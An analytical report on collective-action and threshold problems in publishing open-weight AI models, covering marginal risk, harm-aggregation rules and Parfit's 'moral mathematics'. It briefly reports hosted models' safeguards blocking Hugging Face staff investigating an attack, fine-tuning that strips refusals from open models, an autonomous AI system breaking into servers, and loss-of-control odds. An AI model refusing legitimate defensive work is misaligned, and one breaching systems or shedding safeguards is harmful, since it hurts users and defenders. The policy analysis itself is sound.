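# Collective action and threshold problems in releasing dual-use and open-weight AI models

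## What is the problem, and why does releasing AI models raise it?

A collective action problem arises when each member of a group has good reason to do something, or at least no strong reason not to, but their combined actions cause harm that the group could have avoided. Overfishing and air pollution are textbook cases. AI companies may face this problem when they decide whether to release a model for anyone to download, because several of them have similar models and any single release may make little difference.

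Suppose ten developers have each trained a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and the models are about equally capable. Each developer must decide whether to put its model on the internet. If none does, the models cause no harm, but if all ten do, criminals use them to break into hospitals, banks and water utilities, with an expected harm of 100 units, where a unit is a fixed amount of damage, say a million dollars' worth. Each developer can truthfully say that, given the other nine releases, a world with ten such models is hardly more dangerous than a world with nine. All ten can be right, yet together their releases still cause the 100 units of expected harm, and it is hard to say which of them did wrong.

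The example is simplified, but something similar has happened. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a model named gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed comparably to it on a test of practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published further models of similar capability within weeks, and that neither company presented safety evaluations like OpenAI's. There were four developers here rather than the ten in the example, but each could cite the others' releases to justify its own. Downloadable models are also not far behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. AISI, the UK government's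 AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months.

### What publishing the weights does

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

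The usual alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and users send requests to the model through a chat page or a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements between complete secrecy and complete openness. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. To *withhold* a model is to keep its weights from public download. A developer that withholds a model can still offer hosted access to millions of people, so the choice is seldom between publishing the weights and giving the public no access at all.

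Publishing a model's weights changes who controls its use. A host can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and ban customers, but someone who runs the model on a private machine works unobserved and can leave the filters off. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives only a little more protection. A user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and tamper-resistant training can at best make this tedious. People then share the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of variants there with the refusals deliberately removed, including hundreds of variants of gpt-oss. In joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI,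 more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA describe the provider's safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Users trick hosted models into misbehaving too, and the two companies add that openness alone does not determine how risky a system is.

A developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined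 user will find a copy elsewhere. The developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version either.

A factory owner who sees the air getting worse can cut emissions next year, but none of the ten developers can withdraw a model after publishing it, even if the other nine release enough to push the total too high. An old model may become less dangerous as it becomes obsolete, but it will still be in circulation.

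### What open release is good for

The problem is hard because open release has considerable value. An industry letter published in July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the case for it. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that prohibition is the wrong response. Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and cheap open models create demand for these products. Anthropic sells hosted models and has a commercial interest on the other side, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

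Publishing a model's weights has several benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university, a start-up or a public body in a poor country can adapt a published one to a minority language or to medical note-taking for a tiny fraction of that. Scientists need stable access to a particular model if others are to reproduce their results, and companies that host models regularly retire them. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights themselves; the publication of DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can look for flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Open weights also let customers switch between suppliers, which makes them harder to overcharge.

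*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accepts most of these benefits but qualifies them. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot trace where its biases come from. Open models may increase competition among application makers, but they are unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic gains from open-weight models themselves, so they had to infer the gains from the record of open-source software, which is only suggestive evidence.

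One incident shows how open-weight models can help defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack log, which held more than 17,000 events, with leading hosted models. The hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials were sent outside the company. The case shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block the people responding to an attack, although Hugging Face has an obvious stake in open models and one incident proves little about how often this happens.

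Withholding therefore also does harm, sometimes more than it prevents. In the welfare model of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), immediate open release with safeguards is best when misuse is moderate. When misuse is heavier, the best policy is to give defenders a head start and publish later. Permanent withholding does worse because defenders benefit so much from broad access. These results depend on assumed rather than measured quantities, but they do show that withholding can't be assumed to be the safe choice.

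The ten developers may, then, have no collective problem. Suppose they publish one after another, and each release adds 10 units of harm and 12 of benefit, wherever it comes in the order. The total is 100 units of harm and 120 of benefit. Stopping early would have left the world worse off, so all ten should publish despite the harm. The same holds for any numbers, provided each release does more good than harm *whatever the others have done*.

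Problems can arise with that proviso. Suppose instead that each release brings 6 units of benefit, and that criminals need only one dangerous model, so the first release causes all 100 units of harm and the later ones add none. Ten releases now yield 60 units of benefit and 100 of harm. Yet each developer, taking the other nine releases as given, can correctly say that its own model added 6 units of benefit and no harm. The puzzle arises only when the releases do more harm than good in total, but each developer's own calculation shows no net harm.

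Even people who follow the question closely disagree about which set of numbers resembles the real world. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill, had got out as an open-weight model. He made the claim more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considers comparably capable, and little damage had been visible in that time. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities then appeared in October 2026. Lambert still largely holds his view, but he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The 100 units are an assumption, used to work out what would follow if the joint harm were serious.

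### Free riding, public goods and public bads

Economists call a benefit a *public good* if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others, as with street lighting. A *public bad* is a harm with the same two properties, such as smog. *Free riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If nine of the ten developers withhold their models, everyone gets a safer internet, including the tenth developer. The tenth can still publish and gain the customers and prestige that the other nine gave up. Bengio and colleagues see the same pattern in spending on society's defences against AI misuse, because the benefits are spread so widely that each party tends to underinvest, and because developers bear only part of the harm from the risks they create.

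AI models fit this vocabulary awkwardly, because an open-weight model is close to being a public good itself. Anyone can copy the file, and copying it leaves no less for the next person. But the same file can also contribute to a public bad. A model is *dual-use* if its capabilities serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners. A company can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software. In a test that Lambert describes, the research group Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. A developer that withholds such a model contributes to one public good, protection from misuse, but holds back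 another, the model itself.

Free riding explains why selfish developers would publish too much, but the developers in the example need not be selfish. A developer that cared about every stranger as much as about its own shareholders could still look at the other nine, conclude that its release would make no real difference to the harm, and publish for the sake of the benefits. If its reasoning is mistaken, the mistake must be the claim that its contribution is negligible.

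### Four things "negligible" can mean

That claim is ambiguous. Developers and their critics use the word in at least four senses, and the right reply depends on in which sense the claim is true.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the company's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier. Even a small harm matters, because somebody suffers it. If the ten developers contribute equally, each is responsible for 10 units, which is a modest share of the total but still ten million dollars of damage. To be justified, a release must do enough good to outweigh those 10 units, even though they are a small part of the total.

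**An imperceptible effect.** Suppose the harm is spread over so many victims that none of them could tell nine releases from ten. A hospital's security staff, for example, face slightly more attempted break-ins, and nobody notices. The philosopher Derek Parfit made cases of this kind famous. The dispute is about whether a change that no one can detect makes anyone worse off and, if it doesn't, how a series of such changes can end in disaster. This is a different issue from a test being too coarse to distinguish two models, since we can't infer what victims experience from the limits of a test.

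**A small chance of a large effect.** The harm might occur all at once when enough models are in circulation, with nobody knowing how many are enough. A developer's release might then have a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of causing all 100 units of harm. The developer could truthfully say that its release will probably be harmless, but the risk is not negligible. The expected harm is 10 units, the same as in the case of equal shares.

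**A release may have no effect because others have already released similar models.** OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes a version of this claim. The company ran its biology tests on other open-weight models and found that, on most tests, at least one scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. It judged the release unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the general principle that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. If a release has strictly no effect, the added harm is zero however many people it is multiplied by, so an objection would have to rest on something other than the difference the release makes.

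The claim is often not strictly true. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss covered "most" tests, not all, and the phrase "at or near" allowed for a gap, so OpenAI was claiming partly that the release would have no effect and partly that the effect would be small. The claim also depends on timing, since the first of the ten developers to publish cannot make it. And redundancy reduces the added benefits of a release as well as the added harms. If nine published models already give criminals all the help that a tenth could, they probably also give students, hospitals and security teams most of what the tenth could offer.

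## How do the harms of separate releases add up?

Whether the tenth developer's release adds any harm depends on how the harms of separate releases combine. Under each of three simple rules, ten releases cause 100 units of harm in total, but the amount any one release contributes differs from rule to rule.

Write *H* for the *aggregate risk*, which is the total expected harm from all the models available at a given time. The *marginal risk* of a release is the expected harm it adds to a stated baseline. If the baseline is the set of models already published, then

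marginal risk = *H*(published models plus the new one) − *H*(published models)

### Sum, maximum and threshold

Under a sum rule, each model does its own separate damage, *h*:

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₀

Subtracting the other models' harm from the total leaves the new model's own harm, *h*, regardless of which others have been released. With ten equally harmful models, each release adds 10 units.

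Under a maximum rule, attackers pick the most capable open-weight model and ignore the rest. Let *c* be a published model's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and count a withheld model as 0. Then

*H* = 100 × max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*₁₀)

A release adds harm only to the extent that the model is more capable than the best one already out. If all ten models have a capability of 1, the first release adds all 100 units, as in the earlier example of criminals who need only one model. If the models are unequal, harm increases in steps. A first release at 0.6 adds 60 units, a second at 0.7 adds 10, and a third at 0.7 adds none.

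Under a threshold rule, the harm occurs only once enough models are in circulation. If *k* is the number of releases and the threshold is four, then

*H* = 0 if *k* is less than 4, and *H* = 100 if *k* is 4 or more

A release adds all 100 units of harm if exactly three models are already out, and none otherwise. A release that changes whether the threshold is crossed is *pivotal*. Real developers would seldom know where the threshold lies, so each would face some chance that its release is pivotal.

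| Rule | Harm added by 1st release | By 4th | By 10th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Maximum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Threshold of four | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose again that each release brings 6 units of benefit. Ten releases then leave the world 40 units worse off under every rule, but the net effect of each release depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, each release does 4 units of net harm, so any developer that cares about everyone affected can see that it should withhold its model. Under the maximum rule, the first release does 94 units of net harm, and each later one does 6 units of net good. Under the threshold rule, the fourth release does 94 units of net harm, and every other release does 6 units of net good. The best number of releases is therefore zero under the sum and maximum rules, but three under the threshold rule.

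The table assumes that the developers publish one after another. If they all decide at once, each developer's marginal risk is the harm that would be avoided if it alone held back. Under the sum rule, this is 10 units for each developer, and the ten figures add up to the total. Under the other two rules, it is zero for all ten, although their releases together cause 100 units of harm. Such a harm is *overdetermined*, meaning that it would still occur if any one contributor had acted otherwise. But if exactly four developers publish under the threshold rule, any of the four could have prevented the whole harm, so each has a marginal risk of 100 and the four figures add up to 400. Marginal risks are therefore not shares of the total, and adding up ten developers' honest estimates of them may give a figure far below or far above the real harm.

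### Restraint as a weakest-link good

Economists have studied similar rules for public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that they usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, and he added two alternatives. The smallest contribution sets the level of a *weakest-link good* for everyone, while the largest sets the level of a *best-shot good*. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort (summation). If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over at the lowest point (weakest link). If there are several walls, only the highest matters (best shot).

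Harm under the maximum rule looks like a best-shot case, because the most capable model sets its level. But what developers provide by holding back is protection from that harm, and protection follows the opposite rule. Let a developer's restraint be *r* = 1 − *c*, so that withholding a model entirely counts as 1 and publishing a fully capable one counts as 0. The share of the harm avoided is then

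1 − max(*c*₁, …, *c*₁₀) = min(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₀)

Restraint under the maximum rule is therefore a weakest-link good. If nine developers withhold and the tenth publishes, the smallest *r* is 0 and nobody gets any protection. Under the threshold rule, the protection survives as long as at least seven of the ten withhold.

Economists regard the weakest-link case as comparatively hopeful because nobody can rely on other people's care when the least careful person sets the level of protection. If nine of ten developers withhold their models, the tenth protects everyone, including itself, by withholding its own. Hirshleifer's analysis implies that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones, and best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved in turn,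 and the results strongly confirmed it.

In Varian's model, an extra unit of care from all ten parties has ten times the cost and ten times the benefit for the group that it has for each party. If the parties are identical, the level of care that is best for each is therefore also best for the group, however many parties there are. This is the best stable outcome but not the only one, because no one gains by being careful if everyone else is careless. If the parties' costs differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of care, so adding parties tends to make the system less reliable.

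The hopeful result applies only partly to AI developers, because they differ widely in how much they lose by showing restraint. The parties in Varian's analysis also receive all the benefits of their own care, whereas most victims of a hacked hospital have no connection with the company that published the model.

Many harms will fit none of the rules exactly. Hirshleifer's correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) gives a formula for cases between summation and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest link. Under one mixed rule for the ten developers, the first release would add 55 units of harm and each later one would add 5, for the same total of 100. A late release would then be worthwhile if it brought 6 units of benefit, but not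 if it brought 4. Under a strict maximum rule, both would be worthwhile.

### Which harms follow which rule?

The harms of separate releases come closest to a simple sum in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the supply of models for making these images. The researchers counted variants that people had made by fine-tuning published image models, usually on photographs of one person. On the sharing site Civitai, they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,000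 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these targeted women.

"Celebrity" was a loose label, since one of the women had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar figure in its own survey of Civitai, where 33,804 of 221,304 files were flagged as depicting a real person. Civitai later banned such material, and investigators reported that about 5,000 of the models had moved to Hugging Face.

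These harms add up because the victims are different people. A variant trained on one woman's photographs doesn't produce another woman's face, so the ten-thousandth variant can hurt someone whom the first 9,999 did not. The Oxford figures don't measure how many images users made or how many of those were sexual, because the researchers generated no images themselves for ethical reasons. They also relied on uploaders' tags and couldn't see privately shared variants, so their count is probably too low.

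The variants came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom posted 975. The company that published the original model contributed less directly, and it could argue that the uploaders would otherwise have used another company's model. The release of Flux partly tests that argument. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion became available. If Flux had merely replaced Stable Diffusion, the total number of new variants should have stayed roughly level. Instead, uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. In under five months, Flux variants that depicted real people had about 720,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 760,000 for their Stable Diffusion counterparts. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase. Flux also produced better images than its predecessors, so a maximum rule would predict some increase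 as well. But the figures are evidence against the claim that a second open-weight image model added nothing.

Accidents also grow with use. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that harms such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or assisting a suicide attempt are likely to scale with the number of people exposed, so a company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has done so exposes a further group of users. They did not measure this effect. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm ten people among a million users, and ten such models with a million users each would harm a hundred.

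The harm here grows with people's exposure to faulty models, not with the number of releases. A tenth model creates no new victims if it draws all its users from nine equally faulty ones, but it does if it draws them from a safer hosted service. With open-weight models, the number of accidents also depends on how carefully organisations choose and set up their copies. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, that someone may have weakened a copy's safeguards before an organisation downloads it, without any loss of performance that would reveal the change.

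The chance that an AI system escapes its operators' control can behave like a sum or like a maximum. Williams and colleagues observe that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double it. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one event is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance per model and *n* the number of models. At 1% each, ten models give a total of about 9.6%, and the tenth adds 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the first. At 50% each, the total is 99.9% and the tenth adds only 0.1 points, because a disaster was already nearly certain. Separate models therefore add up when each risk is small and become redundant when each is large. Independence is a strong assumption too. If all the developers use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, their models may fail together or not at all, and the tenth adds little even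 at 1%.

The maximum rule fits best where a model gives *uplift*, meaning extra ability to carry out an attack. A group planning a single biological attack wants the best adviser it can get and gains little from nine worse ones. Developers already reason this way. Wallace and colleagues did so about gpt-oss, and DeepSeek turned the reasoning into a rule in December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable one in four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is weaker than the strongest one in a domain can be released under standard procedures. Comparing by domain makes sense because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available for one kind of attack.

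DeepSeek's policy is stricter than the formula in one respect, since a model that only equals the strongest open one must pass extra checks, although a tie adds nothing under a pure maximum rule. It may be too lenient in another, because it applies the same comparison to manipulation and loss of control, where a weaker model can still add harm by reaching more people or creating another chance of failure. The practices of DeepSeek and OpenAI show how companies think about uplift, but they don't show that actual harm follows the maximum.

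Hacking only partly fits the rule. The best available model determines which systems an attacker can break into, but the number of break-ins depends on how many attackers can use such a model.

The threshold rule is the hardest to support with evidence. Security teams might cope with the attacks that three models make possible but be overwhelmed once a fourth is released, though nobody has located such a point. A threshold of two is easier to imagine. Williams and colleagues warn that models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either could alone. If an attack needs one model's knowledge of chemistry and another's skill at planning, it becomes possible only when the second model is released.

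### When a "redundant" release still adds something

Two models with the same test scores can differ in what they cost to run, which languages they handle well, how easily people can modify them and what hardware they need. The maximum rule ignores all this because it assumes that every attacker can use every model. A more realistic version takes the maximum separately for each potential attacker, over the models that this person knows about and can run, and then adds up the results:

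*H* = sum over attackers of (harm done with the best model each can use)

Suppose there are 100 attackers, each of whom will do 1 unit of harm if they get a capable model. Nine of the ten developers' models need servers that only 80 of the attackers can afford. The tenth has the same scores but runs on a gaming computer, which all 100 can afford. If it comes out last, the first release adds 80 units of harm, the next eight add nothing and the tenth adds 20. The sum and maximum rules are the two extremes of this formula. The sum rule applies when every model reaches a different group of attackers, and the maximum rule applies when every model reaches all of them, so that only the most capable model counts.

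Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a new model to add no misuse risk when an existing model is equally capable and has equally weak safeguards. Attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For instance, an attacker may know only the most famous model, even if a more dangerous one is available. Releasing another dangerous model under a famous name would then add harm that can't be seen by comparing the models' capabilities.

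Running costs can matter as much as reach. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model and claimed that it used 47% fewer tokens per task than the best open-weight model, with comparable results on one widely used index. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes, and each one takes money or computing time. If a token costs the same on both models, a fixed budget covers nearly twice as many tasks on Large 4, whether the user is a software company or an attacker probing thousands of websites. But Large 4 has a trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so it helps well-equipped users more than amateurs.

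Of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Ease of modification may help explain the difference. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise in variants mainly to cheaper fine-tuning.

The benefits grow too, because schools and clinics that couldn't afford to run the other nine models can use one that runs on a gaming computer.

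## Can a release be wrong if its own effect is negligible?

When ten developers publish at once and attackers need only one model, no developer could have prevented the harm by holding back alone. Yet it is hard to believe that none of them did wrong. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of what the wrong might be, part of which he later withdrew. He describes five "mistakes in moral mathematics", which are errors in working out what one act contributes when many people produce a result together.

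He argued against the claim that one person's choice makes no difference when very many people are involved. If that were true, even a perfectly unselfish person would have no reason to contribute. Other motives would weaken too. People who dislike free riding may feel no guilt about withholding a contribution that would have helped nobody, and someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" can happily accept everyone skipping useless contributions.

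### The five mistakes

People often divide a joint result equally among those who produced it. Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and uses rescue cases to show that it leads to bad choices. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to raise the lift. Four volunteers are available, and a fifth person could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Her share of the mine rescue would be twenty lives, which is more than ten, but if she joins, ten people die needlessly. If there are only four volunteers, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere, her share of the mine rescue is 25 lives, which is less than fifty, but all hundred miners die if she leaves.

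Parfit judges an act by comparing outcomes instead of by the agent's share of a collective effect. An act harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been if the agent had acted differently. Marginal risk is based on the same comparison.

The comparison has a problem when several acts would each be enough to cause the harm. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made him worse off, given what the other did. If only the effects of single acts count, neither did wrong, which Parfit considers absurd. It is therefore another mistake to ignore the effects of sets of acts. Under what this report calls the set principle, an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Ten developers who publish at once under the maximum rule are in the same position as the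 gunmen.

Ignoring small chances is also a mistake when the stakes are high or many people take the same risk. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Since there were about two hundred million Americans, an unselfish person had reason to vote if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit more than half as large as the total burden of casting the vote. Likewise, if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance of a catastrophic failure, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon in a country with many reactors, each with many components. Shelly Kagan later built a general argument on chances of this kind.

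People also wrongly leave out trivial effects. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time but may delay a thousand others by two seconds each, which adds up to more than half an hour. If everyone reasons as he does, they all sit in traffic every day. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's later argument for the same point about length of life. Suppose that each member of a community of just over a million people can give either one person an extra year of life or a million others an extra minute each. A year contains about half a million minutes, so if everyone dismisses the minutes as trivial and gives the year, each person gains one year instead of about two.

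It is easy to overlook the harm from an AI release when that harm is spread thinly across many people. If a release forces ten million people to spend an extra dollar each on security, nobody will complain about the dollar, but the total cost is ten million dollars.

### The Drops of Water and the Harmless Torturers

The remaining mistake is to ignore effects that nobody could notice at all, and Parfit's two most famous cases concern it.

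In Parfit's Drops of Water case, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will be driven to the men so the water can be shared equally. Each pint therefore gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. A hundred people have already poured, so each man will get a tenth of a pint and could not notice a thousandth more. If unnoticeable effects never give anyone a reason to act, the other nine hundred people have no reason to pour. Yet if they all pour, every man gets a full pint. Parfit thinks the case proves that people can be obliged to act for the sake of effects nobody will notice.

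Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers illustrates the same point about harm. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days, even though the harm of each act is now spread over many victims.

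One might object that a change nobody can notice isn't a harm or a benefit. Parfit replies with an argument from two assumptions:

- A person's pain cannot get better or worse by an amount the person could not notice.
- "At least as bad as" is transitive. If pain in one outcome is at least as bad as in a second, and in the second at least as bad as in a third, then it is at least as bad in the first as in the third.

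The cart already holds a hundred pints, and we can add the others one at a time. The first assumption implies that the men's thirst with 101 pints is at least as bad as with 100, with 102 at least as bad as with 101, and so on. The second then implies that their thirst with a thousand pints is at least as bad as with a hundred. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false.

Parfit rejects the first, because he thinks people can mind their pain slightly less without being able to tell. Someone who instead rejects the second has to accept that nine hundred pints can together make the thirst far less bad even though no single pint makes it any less bad. Either way, we can't conclude that an act is harmless or permissible just because nobody could notice its effects.

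Another case made Parfit cautious about relying on imperceptible harms. One day only one torturer comes to work, and his victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. He presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he preferred to say that the thousand torturers act wrongly because of what they do *together*.

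The harms that people fear most from open-weight models are usually perceptible. Criminals either get into a hospital's network or they don't, and the staff will know if the systems go down. But releasing a tenth model may change the chance of a break-in without anyone noticing.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argues for evaluating all supposedly imperceptible harms with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how much each exposure raises the chance of harm. One rad of radiation, for instance, causes roughly 0.0002 cancers. She agrees with Parfit's conclusion but thinks his examples are unrealistic, because pain is not the only harm. Someone who inhales an insecticide may feel nothing while the chemical damages cells and makes cancer more likely. On her view, a torturer harms his victim even with a jolt the victim can't feel, because it brings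 the victim closer to feeling pain. We can therefore call his act harmful without first identifying a set of torturers to which he belongs.

She reports Parfit's objection that anyone who denies that pain can change imperceptibly must give up transitivity. She replies that little would be lost, because transitivity is in doubt only for a few words such as "painful" and "red", and instruments can detect most of the bodily changes that matter.

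Her approach suits AI releases better than Parfit's discussion of pain does, but it doesn't cover the gunmen case. Bringing people closer to a threshold increases their risk only if they haven't already crossed it. If the harm occurs at four releases and four models are already out, a fifth doesn't bring anyone closer to the threshold.

### Which developers belong to the group?

Parfit limits the set principle to the *smallest* group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it does, Y, who would have killed him anyway, shoots him dead. The man would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently, so they form the group. He would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved stranger had all acted differently, but the restriction excludes the stranger, who is not to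 blame for the death.

In a variant, Y can save a bystander only by doing something that will kill the man instantly, and he does it because the man is already dying. Y would not have done it if X had not poisoned the man, so the smallest group is now X alone. Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly, even though Y kills the man.

If all ten developers publish at once, the set principle adds little under the sum rule, because each release does 10 units of harm on its own. If every model harms different people, the smallest group responsible for a given victim's injury is a single developer.

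Under the maximum rule, one published model is enough to cause all the harm, so the smallest group that could have prevented it is all ten developers. The principle works most clearly here, because it identifies a definite group even though each member's marginal risk is zero.

Under the threshold rule, if the harm occurs at four releases, any seven of the ten developers could have prevented it by withholding, and no smaller group could have. There are 120 such groups of seven. Each developer belongs to 84 of them and not to the other 36, so the restriction to the smallest group doesn't settle whether a given developer is a member. Parfit saw the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

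Parfit handles cases where a group already has enough contributors by looking at what each person believes. Suppose a water cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when a latecomer arrives with another. If she pours hers in, a pint runs down the drain. The men the cart supplies would then have had just as much water without any one contributor's pint, whether hers or someone else's. But the others had good reason to think their water would be needed, while she could see that hers would not. Parfit concludes that people have no moral reason to join a beneficial group they believe is already large enough.

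Parfit states this rule only for benefits. A matching rule for harms would excuse any developer who believes that enough others have published or are about to. If each of the ten expects the others to publish, it would excuse all ten under both the maximum and the threshold rule, the cases where the set principle was supposed to help. Nefsky notes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his further principles left out the acts he wanted to include.

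When developers release models in sequence, it also matters why the later ones published. Suppose that ten developers publish one after another and attackers need only one model. If the later nine would have published whatever the first one did, they are like the Y who would have shot the man anyway, and all ten belong to the group. If they published only because the first model was already out, they are like the Y who saves a bystander, and the first developer alone is responsible. DeepSeek's policy depends partly on what others have released, since it requires extra checks for models that equal or surpass the strongest downloadable one. But the two kinds of developer are hard to tell apart, because both publish the same files on the same day and both will say that they would have held back if nobody had gone first.

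### Can a release inherit wrongness from the set?

Even a perfect rule for deciding which acts belong to a harmful set wouldn't explain why belonging to it makes an act wrong. Nefsky observes that each torturer can say his own act made no difference and so isn't part of the set that made one. Some philosophers appeal to complicity, arguing that people who intend to take part in a joint project share responsibility for its results, but ten rival companies hardly have a joint project.

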